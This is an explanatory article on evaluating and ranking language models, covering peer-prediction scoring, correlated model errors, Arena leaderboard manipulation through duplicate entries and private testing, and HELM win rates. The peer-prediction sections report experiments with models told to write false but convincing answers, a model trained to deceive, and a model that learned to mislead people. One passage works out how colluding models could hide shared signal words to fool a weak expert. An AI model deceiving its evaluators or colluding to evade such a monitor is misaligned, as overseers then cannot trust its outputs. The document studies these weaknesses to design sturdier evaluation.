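Their remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each has only a 1% chance, it rises to 61%. Whoever finds the article also has to convince about half of her team before the median moves much.

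The remedy doesn't help if a forecaster has better judgment rather than an extra document. Prelec's bonus protects honest minorities only if they are larger than people predicted. If one person in 1,000 gives an answer that people expected 1% to give, her bonus is ln(0.001/0.01) = −2.3.

Miller and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which an employee has her own opinion of a project and some idea of what her boss thinks. If her pay depends on matching the boss, she becomes at least partly a yes-man, and no scoring rule can recover her own opinion from a single report. They recommend asking separately for her opinion and for what she thinks her boss believes, much as the 2022 tournament did.

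This penalty can be large. The superforecasters in that tournament gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. A forecast of 60% would have had a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. If the organizers had instead scored forecasts by their squared distance from the superforecasters' figure, the 60% forecast would have had a penalty of 0.33, and anyone who copied that figure would have had a perfect score.

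## Peer prediction applied to language models

The strongest language models now attempt tasks that few people can grade. Developers often have another model grade the answers (LLM-as-a-judge), but a strong model can fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models.

### Source, target and expert

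The participants, which are the models being scored, all answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, predicts their answers but never grades them. Each round works as follows:

1. One participant is the source and another is the target.
2. The expert gives the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's.
3. The expert reads the source's answer and gives the probability again.
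4. The source earns log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

A participant's score is the sum of the points it earns across all targets and experts, so it scores well if its answers make the others' answers easier to predict. Targets earn no points, but every participant takes both roles and can't tell which one it is answering in.

The answers are passages of reasoning, often hundreds of words long. The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, and shows their answers to three earlier questions. It then gives Alice's answer to a new question, and the researchers calculate the probability that the expert assigns to the text of Bob's answer.

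In the slides for their conference talk, Qiu and colleagues use a geometry puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. (The puzzle appeared on the SAT in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong.)

Suppose the expert assigns probability 0.2 to two participants both answering 4, 0.6 to both answering 3, and 0.2 to them disagreeing. Before seeing the source's answer, it gives the target a 30% chance of answering 4. If the source answers 4, this rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. If the target also answered 4, the source earns ln(0.67/0.3) = 0.80.

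| Source's answer | Target says 4 | Target says 3 | Expected score if the source believes 4 | Expected score if the source believes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.80 | −0.74 | +0.29 | −0.52 |
| 3 | −0.74 | +0.20 | −0.43 | +0.07 |

Although most participants say 3, honesty scores higher in both cases because a source's own belief is again evidence about what the target believes.

### The two theorems

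The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, as the diners and the organizer did in the restaurant example. Everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score.

An honest participant's expected score from each target is the mutual information between the participant's answers and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In the example it is 0.13. Disguising an answer can't increase the mutual information. As with the essay raters, always giving the same answer is an equilibrium but scores 0, and reversing every answer scores as much as honesty if the experts know about the reversal.

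A shared prior is a more reasonable assumption for models trained on much the same data than for people. But overlap in training data can also give models the same false beliefs, and the theorem only shows that the score encourages them to report what they believe. If two models both wrongly think the answer is 3, they can earn a positive score by honestly reporting it.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that each participant's and expert's prior is an independent draw from the same population. With enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, which means that with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. The numbers of participants and experts must each be at least

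16(I + L)/ε × ln[(I + L)/ε + a/δ].

Here, a is the number of possible answers, I limits how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, and L limits how far two agents' probabilities can differ. If I + L = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a multiple-choice question with four options needs about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, the formula gives about 1.6 million of each.

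These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. The main training experiment used only four participants and one expert, so the theorem is better read as a reason to expect larger pools to help.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for language models. A few companies make most of the leading ones, and many smaller models are modified versions of the same base model. The formula counts fifty such versions as fifty participants, but they add much less diversity than fifty unrelated models would.

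Like reciprocal scoring, the method doesn't reward information that nobody else has. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse pool of participants, so that none can be sure it is the only one that has a given piece of information.

### Honesty doesn't guarantee a good ranking

A leaderboard needs scores that put better models higher. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) treats this as a property separate from honesty, and neither theorem establishes it.

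With two participants and an ideal expert, the score can't rank them at all. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(B's answer | A's answer) / Pr(B's answer) = Pr(A's answer | B's answer) / Pr(A's answer),

so A and B earn exactly the same on every question. In the table, a source that says 4 when the target says 3 gets −0.74, and so does one that says 3 when the target says 4. With more participants, the highest expected score goes to the one whose answers have the most in common with everyone else's.

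Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who falls for the trick can't predict the solution. This may well help a real expert, since real experts are far from ideal and might learn more from a good explanation than from a bad one. But whether it makes the ranking accurate needs to be tested in experiments.

### Experiments with small experts

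The researchers assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains from existing benchmarks and kept the answer keys out of the scoring. Their models ranged in size from 135 million to 405 billion parameters.

When Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters took part, the larger ones tended to score higher. Across domains, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so the score seems much more useful for some subjects than for others.

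To test resistance to deception, the researchers told some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

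Their explanation compares the expert to a juror, the source to an informant and the target to a defendant. A capable juror can work out what the defendant will say without much help, but a weak one has to rely on the informant. A misleading informant therefore does more damage when the juror is weak, and loses more points.

The advantage disappears when the expert is strong. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, these were the correlations between the scores and whether individual answers were correct:

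| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues say the correlations are low mainly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. This can't explain why two of the peer prediction correlations are negative. In their FAQ, they recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but the best expert on those tasks may not be the best on tasks nobody can check.

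According to the FAQ, a full run takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge of similar size.

#### Training a model to be truthful again

In the training experiment, the researchers made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the only expert had 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

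This result is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so an answer could score well by resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues address this concern for evaluation by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, and they found the same trend. The trend also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. They don't report a similar check for the training experiment.

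Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models on mathematics using a related score. The models answer in turn, and each earlier answer's score is how much it raises the probability of the final one. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. However, the method trains each model on its own answers and gives the most weight to those with the lowest scores, so it is unclear how far the gains are evidence that high-scoring answers are true.

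### More than one deceiver

The theorems ask whether one participant would gain by deviating while everyone else is honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues also report what happened when they told one, two or three of four Llama participants to deceive:

| Deceivers | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest participants score higher | Honest participants score higher |
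| 2 of 4 | Deceivers score higher | Honest participants score higher |
| 3 of 4 | Deceivers score higher | Mixed results |

With the smaller expert, a participant that switched from honesty to deception lost points on average if the others didn't change, even when most of them were deceptive. This suggests that each deceiver would have a reason to switch to honesty.

But these deceivers each followed their own instruction to write something false and convincing, with no plan to help one another. Participants that could coordinate might use a password, as the Southampton programs did. Suppose two of them end their answers with the same five odd words, chosen by a rule that depends on the question and that the expert can't work out. The expert gives each word a probability of 1 in 1,000 before seeing it in the source's answer, and 1 in 2 afterward. Each colluder then earns 5 × ln 500 = 31 points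 from the other, compared with at most 0.80 in the circle example.

The first theorem rules this out by assuming that the expert knows how everyone's answers are related, which a very small expert doesn't know. The weakness that helps it catch liars might therefore also make it easy to exploit. Qiu and colleagues propose a large and diverse pool here too, but they describe their remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions" and list resistance to collusion as future work.

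### Clones

A developer can also raise its score without deceiving anyone, by entering the same model several times. Suppose two participants correctly say 4 in the circle example and a third says 3. The correct ones average +0.03 per target and the third gets −0.74. If the third participant's developer enters it three times, the copies average −0.27 and the correct participants −0.36, so the wrong answer wins.

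The effect is stronger if the expert can tell from earlier questions that two participants always agree. Over many questions like this one, each copy earns an average of 0.61 from the other and 0.13 from an ordinary participant. In a field of two copies and two ordinary participants, the copies average 0.29 per target and the others 0.13, even if all four are equally accurate.

An organizer could refuse to pair models from the same developer, but related models aren't always easy to identify. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

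### Shared mistakes between different models

Even models that aren't copies make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after accounting for each model's developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

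Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of independent models. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same measure to copies of one model that answer forecasting questions.

| Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
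|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

By this measure, three frontier models from competing companies provide about as much independent evidence as ten copies of a weaker model. They get only about 8% of the test questions wrong, but their shared errors are worrying for peer prediction because each model's wrong answer helps the expert predict the others'.

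*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations (0.74 to 0.82) between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, since any sensible forecasters will miss in the same direction when something surprising happens.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader objection. Two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared or even reversed. But difficulty is estimated from which models fail, so if all the models in the sample share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard.

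Hossain and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their result by adjusting for how the small models did on each question. The average correlation between frontier models barely changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though different questions may be hard for small and frontier models. The cause matters less for peer prediction, because two models that give the same wrong answer make each other easier to predict, whether the question was hard or their training data was misleading.

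The score does limit the reward for habits that the expert already predicts. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". If the expert assigns "oak" a probability of 0.95, a source can earn at most ln(1/0.95) = 0.05 points for predicting it. Mistakes to which the expert assigns a low probability can earn much more.

### Rankings by peers in practice

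Some researchers have models grade one another directly. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks all the models' anonymous answers, including its own. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and rate one another's answers from 1 to 10.

To check the ratings, Margalit and colleagues used the same procedure on two benchmarks with known answers. The models' average ratings from their peers correlated at 0.90 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on a set of mathematics problems. Their ratings of themselves had a much lower correlation with accuracy on TruthfulQA (0.54). Shared mistakes evidently didn't keep the peers from ranking the models well, although the models may have seen these well-known benchmarks in training. On the questions the models wrote, peer ratings of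 individual answers correlated at only 0.52 with those of one human rater.

Margalit and colleagues leave self-ratings out of the ranking, but they acknowledge that a model can still improve its position by marking down its rivals. Peer prediction imposes a larger penalty for hurting rivals. A participant can lower the others' scores by giving an answer that theirs don't help to predict, but with an ideal expert, the participant loses as much from each pairing as its rival does. A developer with a spare entry could use it to lower rivals' scores and let that entry take the loss.

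## Arena: ratings from pairwise votes, and what extra entries do to them

On Arena, the best-known leaderboard for language models, people rather than other models judge the answers. It launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Users choose between replies from two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear after the vote, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

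An Arena vote records only which of two replies someone preferred, so Arena has no raw scores. Extra entries can change the ranking in two ways. First, a producer that enters the same model twice gets two chances at a luckily high rating. Second, if voters disagree about which models are better, adding a model can reverse the order of two others even without any luck.

### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a rating R and assumes that

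probability that A beats B = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

The predicted odds that one model beats another depend only on the difference between their ratings. Arena converts the ratings to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A leads by about 70 points. Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the top model had a 58% win rate against the one in 20th place, a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place.

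With many models, Arena looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. At those ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

A's wins = sum over opponents of (votes against that opponent × probability that A beats it).

A model that wins 60% of its votes against strong opponents therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins 60% against weak ones.

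The formula also requires the results to be consistent. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A must beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If voters split evenly between A and C, no set of ratings can match all three results. The best-fitting ratings are then a compromise that depends on which models are entered and how often each pair met.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that removing an influential model can reorder much of the rest of a Bradley–Terry leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from a set of Arena votes, and found that a family's presence could move another model by one to four places relative to the rest. Removing the same number of votes at random also moved models, so some of this effect was noise, but not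 all of it.

Arena makes several adjustments before it publishes a ranking. Some models take part in far more battles than others, so since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles that occur more often. LMArena's published ranking code includes this step. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also describes corrections for two biases in a newer source of votes, one towards the reply on the left and one towards models from the company that had answered earlier in the same chat. Battles against retired models still count, so a model can affect the ranking after it has left the leaderboard.

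Arena says in its policy that the reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. That may be true for a given list of models, but it doesn't remove the effect of duplicates, because a model entered twice counts as two separate opponents for every other model.

### A second copy as a lottery ticket

A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. Suppose a model's true rating is 5 points below a rival's, and both measured ratings have that standard error. The model will rank above its rival 28% of the time. If its producer enters it twice, at least one copy will rank above the rival 42% of the time.

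Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. In their simplest example, n producers each enter one model and all the models are equally good, so each producer has a 1/n chance of first place. If one of them enters k copies instead, its chance rises to

k / (k + n − 1).

With 20 producers, that is 5% for one entry, 21% for five copies and 51% for 20.

A copy also gives every other model a new opponent. This can help or hurt its producer, because a strong copy takes wins from the original as well as from rivals. But Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. An extra copy then helps the producer as long as the model has a real chance of coming first on some leaderboard the producer cares about, and the producer isn't already almost certain to win there. The leaderboard can be narrow, such as one for open-weight models only.

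The proof assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the problem comes from the limited number of votes, not from an error in the formula. With unlimited votes, all copies would get the same rating, and a second copy would not help.

Hays and colleagues used simulated votes to estimate how much copies might help on Arena's real leaderboards. They treated the published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ones, used each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair, and added up to five copies of one model at a time. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The largest gains were on specialized leaderboards, such as those for coding and expert questions, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

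The models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing. For example, a model that never finishes below third can rise by at most two places. The models that gained most were in a crowded part of the ranking, where a few points gained by chance are enough to pass several others.

The simulation shows what copies could do, but it is not evidence that anyone has entered them for this purpose. Arena lists many closely related entries for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, for instance, it added Claude Opus 5 at two settings for how much effort the model puts into an answer. Users presumably want to compare the settings, but each one also gives the producer another chance at a high rank.

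### When voters disagree

If the Bradley–Terry formula is right and votes are unlimited, no new entrant can reverse the order of two others. The stronger model beats every opponent more often than the weaker one does, so another opponent only adds to its lead. When voters want different things, the stronger model no longer has that advantage against every opponent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when voters' preferences differ, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the options by their Borda counts. They were studying how developers train models on people's preferences, but the result also applies to leaderboards. Hays and colleagues point out that it requires every pair to be compared equally often. Arena's reweighting probably brings its ratings closer to that condition.

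Under the Borda count, an entrant gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks below it. Dividing by the largest possible total gives its average win rate against the other entrants. Suppose 40 out of 100 voters rank three models A, C, B, and the other 60 rank them B, A, C:

| Model | Points from the 40 voters | Points from the 60 voters | Borda count | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
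| A | 80 | 60 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0.6 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.2 |

B beats A by 60 votes to 40, so without C, B's rating is 70 points higher than A's. C loses to A every time and to B 60% of the time. A's average win rate therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when C enters, while B's stays at 0.6. The fitted ratings now put A 53 points ahead and imply that A would beat B 58% of the time, although A still wins only 40% of their battles.

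The result would be the same with a single group of voters if 40% of their prompts asked for code, 60% asked for prose, and the models had different strengths.

A's win is defensible if C is there for some independent reason. Everyone ranks A first or second, while 40% of voters rank B last, and a company choosing one model for all its staff might well prefer A. But if A's producer entered C, the leaderboard measures the producer's choice of opponents as well as the voters' preferences. A second copy of C would raise A's average to 0.8 and leave B's at 0.6.

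In general, when all pairs meet equally often, a new entrant C changes A's lead over B, measured in total win rate, by

(A's win rate against C) − (B's win rate against C).

A's producer wants to add models that A beats much more reliably than its closest rivals do.

#### How far this can move a model

Fleisig and colleagues tried this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model whose duplication would help it most, then added as many as ten copies and refitted the ratings. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most were between one and seven. As in the simulation by Hays and colleagues, a model was easier to move up if several others had slightly higher ratings.

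These figures probably overstate what a producer could achieve on Arena today. The votes date from when GPT-4o was a leading model, and the field was small. Ten copies among 55 models is the same proportion as about 55 copies among the 300 or so models now on the main leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test the method on the live site, for ethical reasons.

They also measured the most helpful model's effect on the same votes they had used to choose it, and assumed that each copy would repeat the original's results. Some of the most helpful models will have looked helpful partly by luck, which a real copy might not repeat because it would get fresh votes.

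A producer would face practical obstacles too. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only "first-party foundation models", so a producer can't enter copies of somebody else's model. It would need a model of its own with the right pattern of wins and losses, and would have to offer that model to the public for at least 30 days. Still, companies often release weaker and cheaper models, and nothing in the policy stops these from helping the flagship.

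People can also try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly, and Arena removes votes from users whose voting patterns look abnormal.

### Testing variants in private

A company can benefit from luck without putting copies on the public leaderboard, because Arena lets it test unreleased models under code names, see the results and choose which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, that Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and that no academic lab tested any.

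The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The next table gives the average size of this error when all the variants are identical, assuming evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known.

| Variants tested | Error in the best rating after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +4 |
| 10 | +17 | +10 |
| 27 | +22 | +13 |
| 50 | +25 | +14 |

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between those.

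Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was just statistical noise. This is correct, since two identical models with those intervals would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a producer that publishes the better of two scores exploits this kind of noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, and probably reflects a real difference in what Arena's users liked.

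The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

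Arena seems to be right about the effect of luck alone. It calls the boost minimal, but at three points per place, 11 points would move a model up nearly four places near the top of the leaderboard. Picking a variant that really is better adds more. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it helps companies find the models people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that companies end up choosing models that suit Arena's users in particular. They also note that each private variant collects more of those users' prompts, which a company could use for training.

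Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers. The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was open to everyone. Arena said any company could test as many variants as it had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year. But Arena promised to state this rule explicitly in a future policy, which suggests the old policy was not entirely clear.

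#### Arena's current rules

Arena's policy now lets producers test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", with no numerical limit. An earlier version from April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), had the same rule. Arena gives the results to the producer privately, and the producer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. But once a public model is being tested, Arena will publish its score whatever the result.

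Arena's main protection is to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if the producer tested the model privately before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in, though the policy doesn't specify how many are enough. This rule is broader than the one Arena planned in its 2025 reply, which would have applied only to producers that tested more than ten models at once.

It also doesn't say whether Arena discards the old votes. If 3,000 lucky votes have raised a score by 11 points, adding 2,000 new ones would still leave it about 6.6 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the error. Arena can do this, and in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month.

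Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules that would require Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three. Publishing every score would let readers see that a model was the best of 27 variants. It would also reveal companies' unreleased work and might lead them to test elsewhere.

### Asking producers to rank their own models

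Hays and colleagues propose a way to make copies useless without having to detect them. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank:

1. Each producer submits a ranking of its own models.
2. The organizer fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes as usual.
3. If a model's rating is higher than that of any model its producer ranked above it, the organizer lowers it to the lowest of those ratings.

Suppose a producer enters two copies and, before seeing the votes, ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 gets 1,069 and copy 2 gets 1,052, both scores stand. If the scores are reversed, copy 2 is lowered to 1,052. In both cases the producer's best score is copy 1's score, so the second copy adds no extra chance of a higher one.

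In the simulations on Arena's ratings, adding copies gained almost nothing under this rule, though a few models could still rise by about two places because the copy changed the opponents that models faced. The final ranking was also more accurate than the usual one, because producers know something about which of their models are better. This advantage disappeared only when the producers' own rankings contained very many mistakes.

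If a producer makes an honest mistake and ranks a weak model first, the ratings of all its other models still drop to that model's rating, even if millions of votes show that they are better. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that follows the producer's ranking only where the models' confidence intervals overlap.

Producers may also have a reason to rank their own models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one. Neither can win overall, but the open-weight model might come first in its own category. If the company honestly ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open-weight model's score too. Applying the rule separately within each category removes this incentive, but the same two models could then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

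A more serious problem is that models arrive on Arena throughout the year. A producer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this.

It also offers no protection when voters disagree, because the proofs assume they agree. In the example with A, B and C, A's producer could enter C and truthfully rank it below A. A would keep its full rating and still overtake B. Arena's policy doesn't currently ask producers for rankings.

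### Giving less weight to weaker models

Fleisig and colleagues borrow a defence from elections. Kiribati has used the Borda count, and researchers have documented parties there running extra candidates to help their favourite. Nauru uses a variant in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Extra candidates seem to help far less there, because moving a rival from 20th to 30th place on a ballot hardly changes the rival's score.

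Arena's voters don't submit full rankings, so Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head results. They then give a win by the model in place r the weight

(1 − β) + β/r,

and fit the ratings as usual. If β is 0, all wins count equally. If β is 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts for about a third as much. These were the effects of adding up to ten copies:

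| β | Largest gain (places) | Average gain (places) | Pairs of models reordered with no copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 7.4% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the average gain. It also changes the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models even when nobody has added copies. A β of 0.5 is arguably better, since it reduces both the largest and the average gain and changes the ranking less.

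None of these settings solves the problem. The average model can still gain between two and three places, and the weights come from a ranking that depends on which models are entered. Some other rating methods, such as Nash averaging, are designed to ignore exact copies, but a producer can easily make a copy that isn't exact.

### Limits on entries, and ties

The simplest defence is to stop companies from entering many similar models at once. Deciding which models are too similar is difficult, since Arena usually can't inspect their inner workings. A strict limit would also keep out models that users want to compare, such as the same model at different effort settings. A cap on each company's total entries would be easier to enforce, but it would affect a company with a wide range of models more than one with a single product.

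Another option is to make small differences count for less. If Arena declared a tie whenever two models' confidence intervals overlapped, a lucky copy would often only tie with models it would otherwise have passed. Arena's rankings used to include ties of this kind. Arena now gives every model a unique rank, with a "rank spread" beside it that shows the best and worst places it could plausibly hold:

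- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A rank spread is more informative than a single number, but it also depends on the other entrants. Suppose A's rating interval runs from 1,505 to 1,515 and B's from 1,494 to 1,504. They don't overlap, so A is first and B is second. Then C enters with an interval from 1,499 to 1,511, which overlaps both. A's rank spread becomes 1 to 2 and B's becomes 2 to 3, so they are now tied, although neither has received a new vote.

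Ties also favor models with few votes. Their intervals are wide, so fewer rivals are clearly better and their best possible rank is higher. Arena still sorts the leaderboard by the unique rank, so a company can advertise first place even when several other models are tied with it, and much of the incentive to enter copies remains.

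## HELM: ranking models by how many others they beat

Arena ranks models by wins because its voters provide no other data. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a family of benchmarks and leaderboards that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in November 2022. CRFM had ordinary benchmark scores for every model but still ranked them by wins. HELM's tasks range from school mathematics to medical exams and translation, and they don't all use the same measure of accuracy.

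Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) thought it dubious to average such different measures, so *HELM Lite* reports the mean win rate instead. This is the share of other models that a model outscores on each benchmark, averaged over all the benchmarks. They acknowledged the disadvantage that the result depends on which models are in the comparison.

### Two weak models change the winner

Suppose model A outscores model B on two of three benchmarks. If they are the only models, A leads 0.67 to 0.33. Then two weaker models, C and D, join.

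| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 76 | 72 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 46 | | 0.44 |
| D | 55 | 57 | 44 | | 0.11 |

B now leads by 0.78 to 0.67, although neither A nor B has changed. A already had a perfect win rate on benchmarks 1 and 2, so beating C and D there adds nothing. B also beats C and D on those benchmarks, which raises its win rate there from 0 to 2/3. On benchmark 3, C and D finish between the two, so B keeps its perfect win rate and A still beats nobody. If C had joined without D, A and B would have tied at 0.67.

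On any benchmark, A's wins minus B's wins equal the number of places by which A finishes ahead. With n models, A's lead in mean win rate is therefore

(average number of places by which A finishes ahead of B) / (n − 1).

With all four models, A finishes one place ahead twice and three places behind once. The average is −1/3 of a place and the lead is −1/9, or about −0.11.

Stanford chose which models to test, so a developer couldn't simply submit decoys, as it could in an open contest. But Stanford's choices still affected the ranking. The first version of HELM Lite covered about 30 models from 11 developers, and five of the models were OpenAI's.

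### Diverse tasks, unstable rankings

The more the benchmarks disagree about models A and B, the fewer new models it takes to reverse their order. Suppose every new model finishes between A and B on the benchmarks where B is ahead, and never between them where A is ahead. If A beats B on 60% of the benchmarks, one new model is enough to put B in front. It takes three if A beats B on 75%, and nine if A beats B on 90%. If A beats B on all of them, no number of new models can put B in front.

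Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt named this problem in the title of a 2024 paper, *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*. An organizer could get a very stable ranking by choosing tasks that all put the models in the same order, but then one task would be as informative as fifty. Extra tasks add information only if they sometimes rank the models differently, and those differences let new models change the order.

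On HELM Lite, GPT-4 had the best mean win rate, but Yi 34B, a much smaller model, was best at answering questions about stories, and Palmyra X V3 was best at translation.

### Mean scores have arbitrary weights

Stanford has since used mean scores on newer leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) gives its best open-weights model, a version of Qwen3 235B, a mean score of 0.786. Adding or removing other models would not change that score, so it avoids the disadvantage that Liang and colleagues acknowledged. But the score depends on how each benchmark measures success, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

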